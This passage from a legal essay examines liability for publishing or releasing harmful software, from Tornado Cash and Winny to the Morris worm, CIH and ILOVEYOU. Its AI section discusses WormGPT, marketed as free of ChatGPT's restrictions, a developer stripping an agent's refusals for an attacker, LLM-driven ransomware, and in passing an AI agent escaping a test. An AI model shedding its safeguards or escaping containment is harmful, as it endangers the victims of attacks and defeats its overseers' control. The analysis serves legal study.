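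Dutch judges had already taken a stricter view. In May 2024 a court in 's-Hertogenbosch convicted the third founder, Alexey Pertsev, of money laundering and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison. The court found that about $1.2 billion had been laundered through Tornado Cash. Pertsev argued that he had only built a tool. The judges answered that the founders had chosen to build one that concealed where money came from and had no effective barrier against criminals. They also held that the founders could not use the tool's independence as an excuse, because they had designed it to run without them. Pertsev appealed, and in February 2025 he left custody under electronic monitoring to prepare his case.

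The Dutch reasoning is persuasive about design choices, because the founders could have predicted the result of giving up control, but it is less persuasive about intention. Dutch law, like German law, ordinarily treats people as intending a result if they knowingly accept a considerable chance of it. Under that approach, anyone who writes a strong privacy tool has reason to worry, even if most of its users are honest.

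The easier cases involve mixers that somebody operates by hand. Roman Sterlingov ran Bitcoin Fog, which took in customers' bitcoin and paid it out again, and a federal appeals court upheld his conviction in September 2026. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that the judges accepted the forensic evidence linking him to the service and the decision to try him in Washington.

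### Winny

Japan's highest court acquitted a software author in a similar case years earlier. In 2002 Isamu Kaneko, a researcher who later worked at the University of Tokyo, released Winny, a free program for sharing files anonymously without a central server. Many people used it to exchange films and games illegally. After police arrested two of them, prosecutors charged Kaneko with aiding their copyright infringement.

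The Kyoto District Court convicted him in 2006 and fined him 1.5 million yen. The Osaka High Court acquitted him in 2009, reasoning that an author is an accomplice only if he encourages people to use the program illegally. In December 2011 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal but found the High Court's test too generous to authors. Under its own test, an author who supplies software with lawful and unlawful uses can be an accomplice if he knows of a specific, imminent infringement and accepts it, or if he knows it is highly likely that more than an exceptional few of the users will infringe and accepts this.

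Kaneko's users met the objective half of the second test, because a large share of the files on Winny, around 40% on one estimate, were shared without permission. The majority still acquitted him because it was not satisfied that he had realised how widespread the infringement would be. He had warned users online not to exchange illegal files. One justice dissented, and his doubts are understandable because Kaneko had reports of the abuse and kept releasing improved versions.

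The number of criminal users matters more in this test than in American law, where even a high proportion is only evidence of intent. Authors can use it to judge roughly when they risk liability, but they can't easily measure it when the program is designed to make its users anonymous.

### Civil claims: *Taamneh* and *Cox*

Few federal laws let victims sue an accomplice. One that does allows Americans injured by international terrorism to sue anyone who aids it "by knowingly providing substantial assistance". Congress added this wording in 2016 and pointed the courts to *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983), according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism*. In that case a professional burglar killed a householder, and his companion, who had kept his accounts and handled his sales, had to pay damages.

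Relatives of a man killed by an Islamic State gunman at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul in 2017 sued Twitter, Google and Facebook under this law. They argued that the companies knew the group was recruiting on their platforms and did too little to remove it. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. The core of the test, according to Jones Day's *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Scope of Liability Under Antiterrorism Act* (2023), is that the defendant must have consciously and culpably taken part in the wrongful act so as to help it succeed. The companies offered services that almost anyone could use, and the plaintiffs could show no real connection between those services and the Reina attack.

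The justices left open the possibility that a seller might be liable if it provided an ordinary service in an unusual way, or if its goods were so dangerous that supplying them to a terrorist group amounted to helping with a foreseeable attack. They cited the morphine wholesaler's case for the second possibility. Akerman's *Social Media Companies Not Liable for Aiding and Abetting ISIS* reports that Justice Jackson described the ruling as narrow in important respects.

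In March 2026 the Court went further in a copyright case. Record companies had won a $1 billion verdict against Cox, an internet provider that kept serving customers after receiving notices that they were pirating music. For decades, appeals courts had held a company liable if it knew of infringement and materially contributed to it (Ochoa, 2026, *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*). The majority seems to have abandoned that rule. According to Kirkland & Ellis (2026), a company is now liable for contributing to infringement only if it induces the infringement or sells a service tailored to it. All nine justices ruled for Cox, but Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, objected that the majority had limited liability unnecessarily.

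The decision does not protect companies that promote illegal use. Ochoa's history of the subject includes *Grokster* (2005), in which the Court held that a file-sharing company is not excused by its software's lawful uses if other evidence shows that it wanted users to infringe. He also quotes a 1911 ruling against a film company that advertised an unauthorised *Ben Hur*. The justices contrasted the company with a seller of spirits who knows that a buyer may use them unlawfully but is merely indifferent.

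### Releasing an AI agent that others turn to crime

When a user tells an AI agent to break into a hospital's network, the user commits the crime. US law treats a person who wilfully causes an act as though he had done it himself, so it should not matter that the agent chose the steps. The developer is in much the same position as a seller of remote access software. If no user wanted a break-in, the developer has not aided a user's crime, and any liability needs another basis.

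A company that releases a general-purpose agent knows that some users will misuse it, but under the American cases that knowledge is not enough to make the company complicit. Most customers use such an agent lawfully, so a jury cannot infer criminal purpose from the sale alone, although it could with the blank cards. *Cox* supports the same conclusion. It is a copyright case, so other courts need not follow it on hacking, but in *The Supreme Court Reins In ISP Copyright Liability*, Knobbe Martens expects that it may affect generative AI services.

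The position changes if the developer markets the agent to criminals. In 2023 Krebs on Security profiled the Portuguese programmer behind WormGPT, a chatbot service advertised as a way to write malicious software without ChatGPT's restrictions. Customers tried to use it for ransomware and phishing, and he began adding restrictions. This advertising resembles Grubbs's, and adding restrictions later would not undo help he had already given. A developer who removes an agent's refusals for one customer, after learning that the customer wants to attack a particular company, would face an even greater risk of liability, even if every other customer were honest.

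It also matters whether the company runs the agent on its own servers, because it may then have a record of each break-in and can close the account. If staff discover that a customer is attacking a hospital and keep the agent working for him, they know of a specific crime and are actively supplying the means to commit it. That looks more like the morphine wholesaler's conduct than Twitter's, although the company could argue that, as in *Taamneh*, it had merely failed to cut off a service open to everyone. That argument would be weak if the company had given the customer technical help or raised his usage limits after finding out.

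A developer who publishes the model for anyone to download loses that control, as Kaneko and the Tornado Cash founders did. Crimes he learns about afterwards cannot show what he intended at release, but they can be evidence of his intent when he publishes an improved version. Under the Japanese test, he would probably not be liable if criminals were a tiny fraction of millions of users. His risk would be greater in the Netherlands, where judges might ask why he released a capable hacking agent with safeguards he knew anyone could remove.

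## Publishing harmful code as research or speech

A researcher who publishes a working attack can sometimes rely on freedom of speech. In the United States, the First Amendment limits the government's power to punish publication, and an author charged under any of the American laws described so far may argue that his code is speech. Authors in Britain, Germany and Japan depend mainly on the wording of the offences and on any legal protection for research.

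### Code as speech

In the 1990s, United States export controls required anyone who wanted to post encryption software online to get a government licence first. Two academics, Daniel Bernstein and Peter Junger, sued. Krause (2026) reviews both cases in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, a later ruling on files for 3D-printing guns.

In *Bernstein* (1999), the Ninth Circuit held that encryption source code was expressive because cryptographers use it to state their ideas precisely and check one another's work. The court did not rule on object code, the machine-language version that computers run. One judge dissented, arguing that source code is a tool for building programs. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case but never reheard it, so the opinion is not binding anywhere.

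The Sixth Circuit went further in *Junger* (2000), holding that the First Amendment protects all source code. It compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. The court then considered what code does in deciding how much regulation is acceptable. It chose intermediate scrutiny, which lets the government restrict speech to serve a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing ideas, if it restricts no more than it needs to.

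*Universal v. Corley* (2001) showed how limited free-speech protection for code can be. Eric Corley, who published a hackers' magazine, had posted a program that unlocked the copy protection on DVDs. The Second Circuit accepted that both source code and object code can be speech when one programmer is communicating with another. But it upheld the federal ban on distributing such programs because the ban applied to the code's capacity to instruct a computer. Corley argued that a person still has to choose to run the program, but the judges thought that this momentary human act did not make the program any less functional.

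The function matters because it determines how much the reader still has to do. Someone who reads an article about a security hole must understand it, write an attack and get it to work, while someone who downloads a finished worm only has to start it. The more of this work a file does by itself, the stronger the government's argument that it is regulating a tool and not an idea. None of these cases offers much protection to someone who distributes finished malware, even though "code is speech" became a popular slogan after them.

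### Speech that helps others commit crimes

Even ordinary speech can be criminal. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader and held that the government may punish people for advocating lawbreaking only if they mean to produce imminent lawless action and are likely to produce it. Four years later, in *Hess v. Indiana*, it applied the test to a protester who had talked of taking the street "later", and held that lawless action at some indefinite future time was not imminent. The test would easily protect a researcher's article on a security hole, because the article does not urge anyone to break the law and a criminal who uses it will probably do so weeks afterwards.

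*Brandenburg* is about persuading people to break the law, but attack code mostly equips people who have already decided to do so. The leading case on that kind of help is *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997). In 1993 a contract killer followed many of the instructions in a book called *Hit Man* when he murdered a woman, her disabled son and his nurse in Maryland. The victims' relatives sued the publisher for aiding and abetting the murders. To get a quick ruling on the First Amendment, the publisher conceded that it had intended criminals to use the book for murder. The Fourth Circuit held that the First Amendment was no defence on those facts, and the publisher later settled and stopped selling the book.

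The concession makes *Rice* a poor guide to most publications, since hardly any publisher would admit the same thing. The court also distinguished the case from those in which a publisher merely foresees that some readers will misuse what they learn. In a similar earlier case, *United States v. Mendelsohn* (1990), the defendants had supplied a program for recording illegal bets. The Ninth Circuit held that the program was too closely tied to the gambling to count as protected speech.

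"Crime-Facilitating Speech", by the law professor Eugene Volokh (*Stanford Law Review*, 2005), covers any communication that makes it easier for someone to commit a crime or get away with one, whether or not the speaker wants that. Examples include chemistry textbooks, newspaper reports of how a robbery worked and accounts of security holes. Most of this speech is also useful to honest people, and the speaker can't limit it to them.

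Many lawyers would draw the line at the speaker's intention. Volokh found this unsatisfactory because two authors can publish identical material with identical effects, and a jury will have to guess which of them wanted the crimes. Honest authors would then censor themselves for fear of a wrong guess. He would instead allow restrictions in three situations:

- The speaker tells a few people who he knows are likely to use the information for crime.
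- The information has almost no lawful use, as with somebody else's password.
- The harm could be extraordinary, on the scale of a nuclear attack or a plague.

The first of these three lines would cover Grubbs, who advised individual customers on how to hide from their victims. An article about a security hole in a web browser would fall outside all three. Ready-to-run ransomware could reasonably fall on either side of the second line, because it has almost no lawful use for the general public but antivirus companies study samples every day.

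Volokh's proposal is not the law. In *United States v. Hansen* (2023), which concerned a statute against encouraging illegal immigration, the Supreme Court treated speech intended to bring about a particular unlawful act as unprotected, so intent remains central. Someone who publishes attack code without a particular crime in mind is in a much safer legal position than someone who sends it to a friend with the name of a target.

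### The Third Circuit on gun-printing files

The newest litigation on harmful code involves Defense Distributed, a Texas company that publishes files for making working firearms on a 3D printer. In 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to distribute to unlicensed residents any instructions, in the form of a digital model, that "may be used to program" a printer to make a firearm or its parts. The company sued, and spent several years arguing about whether a court in Texas or New Jersey should hear the case.

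On 12 February 2026 the Third Circuit ruled unanimously against it. Judge Krause separated the question of whether the First Amendment covers a piece of code from the question of how strongly it protects that code, which earlier courts had tended to treat as one. She held that because code is inherently functional, an author cannot assume it is covered and must show that the use the law restricts involves communicating ideas. The First Amendment does not cover purely functional code with no expressive purpose or use.

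Krause rejected the comparison with a musical score because a score has no purely functional use. She also borrowed an example from Orin Kerr, who had criticised the protection of code as early as 2000. In his example, robbing a bank is an excellent way to teach somebody how to do it, but the robber has no right to rob the bank. Defense Distributed also argued that its files were speech because they were information. Krause answered that courts have refused to treat aeronautical charts as speech, though they are full of information, because pilots use them much like a compass.

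Under her test a court must look at the following:

- the technical nature of the code, such as whether it is source code or object code
- how people use it
- who is communicating with whom, or with what
- what the code is for
- what it communicates, if anything

Defense Distributed lost because it told the court almost nothing about its files. Its complaint listed file types and asserted that every file had technical, artistic and political value "in the abstract". The trial judge invited the company to add detail, and it declined.

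Krause wrote that laws against distributing "destructive viruses or ransomware" are not unconstitutional merely because they restrict what programmers can express. The remark was not necessary to decide a case about guns, so other judges can disregard it, but few are likely to. Congress could probably ban the distribution of ransomware without violating the First Amendment, provided that the law left people free to discuss and explain the code.

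Krause also found New Jersey's wording clear enough. The company had argued that a file useless to one programmer might be useful to another. She replied that the law covers a narrow category of files, and that whether one of them can program a printer to make a gun is an ordinary question of fact. Legislators who prefer a test of function to one of purpose will probably quote that answer.

Under this test, whether the student's worm is covered depends on how she publishes it. If she prints the source code in a dissertation with a commentary, she is addressing other programmers, and the code helps to explain her argument. If she posts only the finished program, under the name of the system it attacks, her case for coverage is very weak. A company that publishes an AI model for download may also struggle to claim coverage, because the file consists of billions of numbers that nobody reads,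 and people want it for what the model can do. However, researchers do study such files to learn how models work, which might count as an expressive use.

Opinions differ on who gained from the ruling. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) describes it as improving technology companies' chances of protection, because the court accepted that code can be speech. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026), a law journal article, treats it as both a new test and a new obstacle. The obstacle seems to matter more for people who write harmful software, since under *Junger* they would not have had to prove that their source code expresses anything.

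Defense Distributed (2026) has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers communicative code "without more" or only when it shows further signs of expression. The Court's official record of the case, *Defense Distributed v. Jennifer Davenport, Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), shows that New Jersey first chose not to respond. The Court asked for a response in September, which usually means that at least one justice is interested, and the state filed its opposition on 25 November. By early December the justices had not decided whether to take the case, and they reject the great majority of such requests.

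### California against the Gatalog Foundation

California's suit raises the questions of both speech and complicity. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in February 2026, the Gatalog Foundation, the company CTRLPew and three men connected with them offered free files for more than 150 designs of guns and banned accessories. The defendants are based largely in Florida. An analyst working for the state used a computer in California to download all the files, and a state agent printed and assembled a working handgun from one of the designs in eight and a half hours.

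The state relies on two laws aimed specifically at this conduct. One, from 2023, restricts distributing gun-printing code to unlicensed people. The other, in effect since 1 January 2026, forbids anyone to knowingly, wilfully or recklessly "aid, abet, promote, or facilitate" the unlawful manufacture of firearms. Federal law requires an accomplice to act with the purpose of furthering the crime, but under this law a reckless publisher could be liable even if he hoped unlicensed people wouldn't print his designs. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $25,000. The analyst downloaded the files again on 7 January 2026, presumably so that the state could point to a download after the newer law took effect.

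Much of the state's evidence is similar to that in the cases about remote access tools. The City of San Francisco, whose lawyers brought the suit jointly with the state, accuses the defendants of encouraging users to defy gun laws. The state adds that the foundation's leaders approve each design, that most designs come with instructions, and that one site told readers an untraceable gun gave them a "veto power on par with their government". On its own, that last statement is political advocacy, which *Brandenburg* protects, but a court may still use it as evidence of what the publishers wanted. Another design came with a promise to guide Californians through an "entire legal process", which the state says is illegal without a licence. The promise helps the state show that the publishers had California in mind, but it hardly suggests that they wanted readers to break the law.

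CTRLPew sued back in a federal court in Florida on 11 February (Bloomberg Law, *Bonta ‘Ghost Gun’ Blueprint Suit Draws First Amendment Challenge*, 2026), the day before the Third Circuit ruled. The company's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 May, supplied the kind of detail that Defense Distributed had left out. It describes the files as digital sculptures that people open, rotate, search for jokes and discuss. One is a pistol frame covered in hearts and a cartoon of Josh Shapiro, the governor of Pennsylvania, with a slogan mocking his views on serial numbers. The files contain no printer commands, and a user needs separate software to create them.

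The last point is the company's best argument on function, and a similar argument applies to software, since source code does nothing until someone compiles it into object code. But *Corley* suggests that courts give little weight to a short mechanical step. The state says the extra software is free and the process is straightforward. The satirical pistol is strongly expressive, and a court might protect it while allowing California to restrict the plainer designs, which seems sensible.

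CTRLPew wants the Florida court to bar California from applying its laws to publication in Florida, but it does not ask the court to stop the Californian case. It says that its manager, Alexander Holladay, has stopped publishing new gun designs. It also objects that California is seeking penalties for material posted years before some of the provisions took effect. By May, California had asked its own court for a preliminary injunction, an order that would restrict the defendants before trial. The argument over territory matters to malware authors because anything posted on an open website is available in every state, including the strictest one.

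### Policies and defences for security research

Since May 2022, the Justice Department has told federal prosecutors to decline CFAA charges where the evidence shows that a person was doing, and meant to do, good-faith security research. The department defines such research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the findings mainly to make that kind of system safer. Looking for flaws to extort money from a system's owners does not qualify. Prosecutors must also consult the department's computer crime specialists before bringing any CFAA charge.

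The policy concerns access to computers, so it is most useful to people who test systems that belong to others. An author who runs her attack program only on her own machines does not need it. The policy does not directly address publishing the program, but a prosecutor who wanted to treat her as an accomplice in someone else's intrusion would presumably consider her purpose.

The Justice Department's policy against charging good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) does not bind state or foreign prosecutors, who can charge a researcher under their own laws. A company whose systems she has tested can still sue her under the CFAA, and federal prosecutors can charge her under other statutes, such as 18 U.S.C. § 2512 on interception devices. The policy gives her no rights that she can enforce in court, and a later attorney general can withdraw it.

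The department took its definition from an exemption in copyright law that lets researchers break digital locks to look for security flaws. The exemption does not cover distributing the tools to do this, so it would not have helped Corley. Lawmakers seem more willing to excuse researchers' own testing than their distribution of tools.

Britain has no such policy and no statutory defence for research. The CyberUp Campaign proposes that a court consider whether the benefits of the work outweighed the harm, whether the researcher acted proportionately, what she intended and whether she was competent. In December 2025 Dan Jarvis, then the security minister, said the government was looking at a defence for researchers who find and share vulnerabilities, if they meet certain safeguards. Creating that defence would take an Act of Parliament, so his speech does not protect researchers from prosecution.

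As Jarvis described it, the defence seems to concern unauthorised access. That would help authors indirectly, because section 3A, the British offence covering hacking tools, applies only where someone is to use the tool for a hacking offence. If good-faith probing were no longer an offence, an author could safely supply tools for it. But unless Parliament extended the defence to supply, she would still risk liability for publishing an attack that criminals were also likely to use.

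### The New York University ransomware prototype

In August 2025 the Slovak security company ESET announced that it had discovered the first known ransomware driven by AI, which it named PromptLock. Its analysts had found samples on VirusTotal, a website that checks files with many antivirus programs and shares them with security companies. They said the program looked unfinished and that they had seen no attacks using it. After the news spread, a team at New York University's engineering school recognised the program as its own research prototype, and ESET corrected its account.

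In *Ransomware 3.0*, Md Raz and colleagues (2025) describe a ransomware prototype that carried written instructions for a language model, which produced the code for each stage of an attack when the program ran. The code could differ each time, which might make it harder for antivirus software to recognise. The researchers tested the prototype in a laboratory to see whether a model could run a whole ransomware attack without human direction, and said that the program would not work outside that setting. They uploaded it to VirusTotal during testing without labelling it as academic work.

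If the New York team had done the same work in London, they would not be guilty of making a hacking tool under section 3A, because they intended to run the prototype only on their own machines. Uploading it to VirusTotal is a closer case, because that supplies the program to others, and a supplier can be guilty just for believing that criminal use is likely. The program's characteristics would not help the team much under the guidance to prosecutors, because it is ransomware, is not sold commercially and has no base of ordinary users. But the people who download samples from VirusTotal are mostly defenders, so it would be difficult to show that the team believed a crime was likely to follow. The risk would rise if they posted a working copy on a public website for anyone to take.

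In Japan, the purpose requirement in Articles 168-2 and 168-3 would protect the university researchers, because they did not mean the program to run on the computer of anyone who was unaware of what it was. The missing label on their VirusTotal sample might worry a Japanese lawyer, but a security analyst who opens a sample from there expects malware. Ryuki Hayashi was guilty because he wanted to extort money with his AI-written ransomware. The university's program seems to have been more capable than his, so a court that compared only the code could easily have convicted the wrong party.

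The prototype's authors committed no obvious offence under US federal law. They did not damage, or try to damage, any computer without authorisation. The wiretapping law does not apply because ransomware does not intercept communications. They were not working with a criminal whose attack they wanted to succeed. They would need the protection of the Justice Department's policy or the First Amendment only if Congress or a state banned making or distributing ransomware.

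The team's paper would plainly be speech, but the program would be a harder case. Its central part consists of instructions in ordinary English, which anyone can read and which also make a computer carry out an attack. The courts' distinction between source code for humans and object code for machines does not fit such a text well. Krause's other questions would probably matter more, and the team could answer them better than most ransomware authors because it wrote the instructions to demonstrate a danger to fellow researchers.

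### The argument over publication

The case for restricting publication is that some readers will use the code, and using it takes less skill than writing it. In 2015 a Turkish programmer, Utku Sen, published the source code of a simple ransomware program called Hidden Tear for educational purposes. He warned people not to use it for crime and said he had deliberately left a weakness in it so that victims could recover their files. Within months, criminals were attacking people with modified versions. Sen eventually took the code down, but by then others had copies.

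Defenders reply that they need working code too. The quickest way for a company to check that a repair works is to try the attack. Antivirus firms need samples to write detection rules. Some software makers fix a flaw only after a public demonstration embarrasses them. Secrecy is also least effective against the most important attackers, because a well-funded group may already have found the flaw, and keeping it secret would then leave only the victims uninformed.

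This reply is convincing for a flaw that somebody can repair. Many researchers therefore tell the software maker first, allow a fixed period for a repair, often 90 days, and then publish. The reply is less convincing for a general-purpose weapon like Hidden Tear, which exploited no particular flaw, so publishing it put no pressure on anyone to fix something. Security firms could have learnt as much from a copy that Sen sent them directly. The New York team's paper seems worth publishing on either view, since it warned of a new kind of attack and most readers could understand the warning without the program.

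In the countries covered here, liability does not depend on whether publication did more good than harm, so an author can be careless about publishing, as Sen arguably was, without committing a crime.

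## Programs that cause harm their authors did not plan

In most of the cases so far, the harm came from people who obtained an author's software and chose to use it. A worm can cause harm without such a person because it keeps copying itself after its author stops giving commands. The author may have wanted it to spread without breaking anything, or may never have wanted it to leave the author's laptop. The leading American case is *United States v. Morris*, in which a student released a worm that spread much faster than he had calculated.

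### The Morris worm

In October 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year doctoral student in computer science at Cornell University, began writing a worm to show how poor computer network security was, according to the Second Circuit's *United States v. Morris* (1991). The worm could enter a computer in four ways. It could exploit a bug in a mail program or a bug in "finger", a program for looking up a machine's users. It could also use a feature that let people with privileges on one computer use a second one without a password, or it could guess passwords.

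Morris wanted the worm to spread widely without attracting attention. Several copies on one computer would slow it down and eventually crash it, so he programmed the worm to check whether a computer already held a copy, and to copy itself only if the answer was no. But other programmers could have kept the worm out by making their computers falsely answer yes, so Morris made the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time it received a yes.

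Morris had badly underestimated how often copies of the worm would check the same computer. A computer that reported 70 times in a day that it already had the worm would gain ten extra copies, each of which would start checking other computers. He had designed the worm to die when somebody shut the computer down, which typically happened every week or two, but the copies built up much faster.

Morris released the worm on 2 November 1988 from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to hide that it came from Cornell. Machines at universities, military sites and medical research facilities crashed or stopped responding. When Morris realised what was happening, he contacted a friend at Harvard, and they eventually sent an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm. The network was so clogged that the message arrived too late. Dealing with the worm cost each site between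 $200 and more than $53,000.

A jury convicted Morris under the 1986 version of the CFAA's damage offence. The trial judge sentenced him to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service, a $10,050 fine and the costs of his supervision. Morris had disguised the worm's origin and made it hard to remove, which seems at odds with a demonstration. The appeal judges nonetheless accepted that he had meant to demonstrate weak security, but held that this purpose made no difference to his guilt.

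### What "intentionally" covered

The 1986 offence applied to anyone who "intentionally accesses a Federal interest computer without authorization" and by doing so damages information or prevents authorised use, causing a loss of at least $1,000. Federal interest computers included government and bank computers, and any computer involved in an offence that crossed state lines.

Morris argued that "intentionally" applied to both halves of the sentence, so prosecutors had to prove that he meant to stop people using their computers. That would have been hard, since he had taken steps to avoid crashing anything. The government argued that the word applied only to the access, citing the comma between the two halves.

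Courts had often applied an adverb like "intentionally" to a later phrase despite a comma, so the judges did not think the comma could settle the question and turned to the statute's history. In 1986 Congress had raised the standard for access from "knowingly" to "intentionally" because it was worried about people who stumble into someone else's files by accident. That worry was about access, not damage. The 1984 version of the offence had also stated the mental requirement for both the access and the harm. The 1986 version stated it only next to the access, and the judges inferred that Congress had meant the change.

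Morris replied that some other offences in the Act still stated two mental requirements because the two differed, as in the offence of knowingly accessing secret information with intent to injure the United States. Where the same requirement applied throughout, he argued, Congress needed to state it only once. The judges called this plausible, but it could not explain why the 1984 text had repeated "knowingly".

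Morris had stronger support in the committee reports. The Senate report described the new offence as aimed at people who "intentionally alter, damage, or destroy" data, and the House committee called it a "malicious damage" felony. The judges dismissed these remarks as isolated language. This seems the weakest part of the opinion, because both committees were describing the offence that Morris faced, and any real doubt should have counted in his favour. The comparison with the 1984 text is still a respectable reason for the result. After *Morris*, someone who intended the access was guilty even if he did not want or expect the damage.

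### Access to computers he never chose

Morris also argued that he had not accessed anything "without authorization". He had permission to use computers at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley, all of them connected to the network, so at most he had exceeded his permission, which this offence did not cover. The judges answered that he had used holes in the mail program and finger to get into other people's machines, rather than using the programs to send mail or look up users. The worm also guessed passwords, and he had designed it to spread to computers where he had no account. Congress did not mean to punish only complete outsiders, either. The Senate report gave the example of a Labor Department employee who uses the department's computers to get into one at the FBI.

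Morris did not choose the individual machines his worm infected, and he probably could not have listed them. The court still treated releasing the worm as unauthorised access to the federal computers it reached, including NASA's. An author who releases a self-spreading program therefore cannot escape liability by saying he did not choose the victim.

But Morris did release his worm, and he meant it to enter strangers' computers. He was mistaken only about what it would do there. Suppose the student who keeps a worm on her laptop had joined a university network without thinking, and the worm had got out. She might have caused as much damage, but she would not have intended to access anyone's computer. According to the Senate report, Congress did not want to punish "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" access. The court relied on that passage, so the opinion supports her defense more than a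 prosecution. It would not help her if she had joined the network to let the worm spread. If a friend had copied the worm and released it, the access would be the friend's, and she would be liable only if she were complicit.

The deliberate release also limits how far *Morris* can apply to a laboratory whose AI agent breaks out of a test.

### How Congress divided the offence

In 1994 Congress rewrote the damage offence to focus on sending harmful code. One part, reproduced in *Computer Crime Provision of the Crime Bill*, covered anyone who knowingly transmitted a program "with reckless disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk" that it would cause damage. It did not mention access. The author still had to transmit the program knowingly, so this part would not have covered the student who joined the network without thinking, but it might have covered someone who sent out a worm hoping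 it was harmless.

Two years later, in 1996, Congress replaced this version with the three-part structure that is still in use today. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *The National Information Infrastructure Protection Act of 1995* (1996) argues that people who have permission to use a computer should face prosecution only for damage they intend, while people who break in should be criminally liable for all the damage they cause, because "it is the intentional act of trespass that makes the conduct criminal". Otherwise, hackers could break in knowing that even enormous accidental damage would be no crime.

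Part (A) covers intentionally causing damage by transmitting code, which prosecutors accused Marcus Hutchins of attempting. Unlike parts (B) and (C), it does not require a break-in. The table follows the current text of the CFAA in *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, a title of the United States Code.

| Offence | Fault needed for the access | Fault needed for the damage | Maximum for a first offence |
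|---|---|---|---|
| § 1030(a)(5)(B) | Intent | Recklessness | One year in prison, or five if the harm is serious |
| § 1030(a)(5)(C) | Intent | None, but the damage must be accompanied by loss | One year in prison |

Serious harm includes losses of $5,000 within a year and a threat to public health.

In part (B), recklessness concerns only the damage. The Ninth Circuit's *Reckless Damage to a Protected Computer*, a model instruction for juries, lists intentional access and reckless damage as separate elements that prosecutors must prove. A tester who suspects that a cable still connects his laboratory to a hospital, and runs a worm anyway, is reckless about both whether the worm will reach the hospital and what it will do there. He has not committed the offence in part (B), because he did not intend the access. A teenager who deliberately enters one of the hospital's computers to look around,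 and crashes it by accident, has committed the offence in part (C) if the crash costs the hospital money.

The tester seems at least as blameworthy as the teenager. The committee's reasoning explains the difference in their treatment, but the committee was thinking of hackers who break in and then do more damage than they meant to, not people who run a dangerous program and leave the break-in to chance.

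Morris would be guilty under part (C) today, and probably under part (B) as well. He knew that several copies could crash a computer, which is why he made the worm check for existing copies, but he then weakened that check. Because of the losses, he could be sentenced to up to five years in prison.

### Chen Ing-hau and the CIH virus

Taiwan already had an offence that might have covered Chen Ing-hau's virus, but for a year nobody asked the authorities to use it. Chen wrote the virus in 1998 while studying at the Tatung Institute of Technology. It became known as CIH, after his initials, or as Chernobyl. It infected Windows programs and lay dormant until 26 April, the anniversary of the Chernobyl accident, when it tried to erase the hard drive and stop the computer from restarting. The Taipei Times (2000) reports that it crashed more than half a million computers in 1999. Its victims included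 an airport in Izmir, Turkey's state television station and the Korean Supreme Court.

Accounts differ on how the virus got out. Ching Chi-jen (2001), a prosecutor at Taiwan's Ministry of Justice, wrote in a research report that Chen created the virus in revenge after an antivirus program he had bought crashed his computer. He hid it in popular programs and uploaded them to his college's website. He soon took them down, but other people had already copied them to free download sites.

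In the Los Angeles Times' *Taiwan College Says Ex-Student Wrote Virus* (1999), the college's dean of student affairs said that Chen had warned fellow students not to spread the virus. The college gave him a demerit in April 1998, after the virus began to damage a data system shared between colleges, but did not expel him. The dean was not sure how the virus had caused so much destruction. A spokesperson for XLinux International later said that Chen had never intended it to get out.

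These accounts may all be partly true, since a student who uploads a virus can regret it and start warning people. In Ching's account, which is the most specific, strangers did much of the spreading, but Chen released the program himself, if only briefly, and taking the files down would not have undone that.

Military authorities questioned Chen in April 1999, during his compulsory service, according to The Register's *Chernobyl virus author faces 3-years in chokey* (2000). The Irish Times reported that he admitted creating the virus. But the authorities could not pursue the case unless a victim complained, and no person or company in Taiwan or abroad had done so. The virus had spared most Taiwanese users. It struck again on 26 April 2000 and destroyed the hard drive of a Taiwanese high school student, who complained. Police detained Chen that September. He seems not to have been convicted.

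Ching identifies the relevant law as Article 352 of Taiwan's Criminal Code, which set a penalty of up to three years in prison for damaging electronic records or interfering with their processing. She notes that interference had to be intentional. Even with a complaint, Chen could therefore have argued that the virus spread against his wishes, although the uploading would have made that hard to believe.

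In June 2003 the legislature added a chapter on computer crime to the Code. Article 362, in that chapter, applies to anyone who makes a program solely for committing the chapter's offences, for his own or others' use, if harm results. The maximum sentence is five years, and prosecutors do not need a complaint. Yeh Chi-hsin, a prosecutor who took part in the drafting, wrote in *我國刑法電腦犯罪修正條文之立法比較及實務問題研究* that very few of the computer crime cases of the previous six or seven years would have met Article 362's conditions. He gave CIH as the example.

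Some members of the drafting group had strongly opposed even this narrow offence because they feared it would harm the software industry and academic research. The offence does not cover selling, distributing or possessing malicious programs. It also requires harm, so someone in Taiwan who writes a worm intending to release it but leaves it on her drive is not guilty under Article 362, whereas in Japan she would be guilty as soon as she finished it.

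### Onel de Guzman and ILOVEYOU

The Philippines had no law against hacking when the ILOVEYOU worm began to spread on 4 May 2000. It arrived as an email attachment that looked like a love letter. Opening the attachment overwrote files, stole passwords and sent copies to everyone in the victim's Outlook address book. The worm reportedly infected 45 million machines within a day.

Investigators soon suspected Onel de Guzman, a computer student in Manila. According to CBS News' *Love Bug Suspect Off The Hook*, internet providers had traced the worm to a telephone line in his apartment. His college had rejected his thesis proposal for a program to steal internet passwords, and his teachers noticed that the program resembled the worm. Agents who searched the apartment took disks and telephones but found no computer. De Guzman said only that he might have released the worm by accident.

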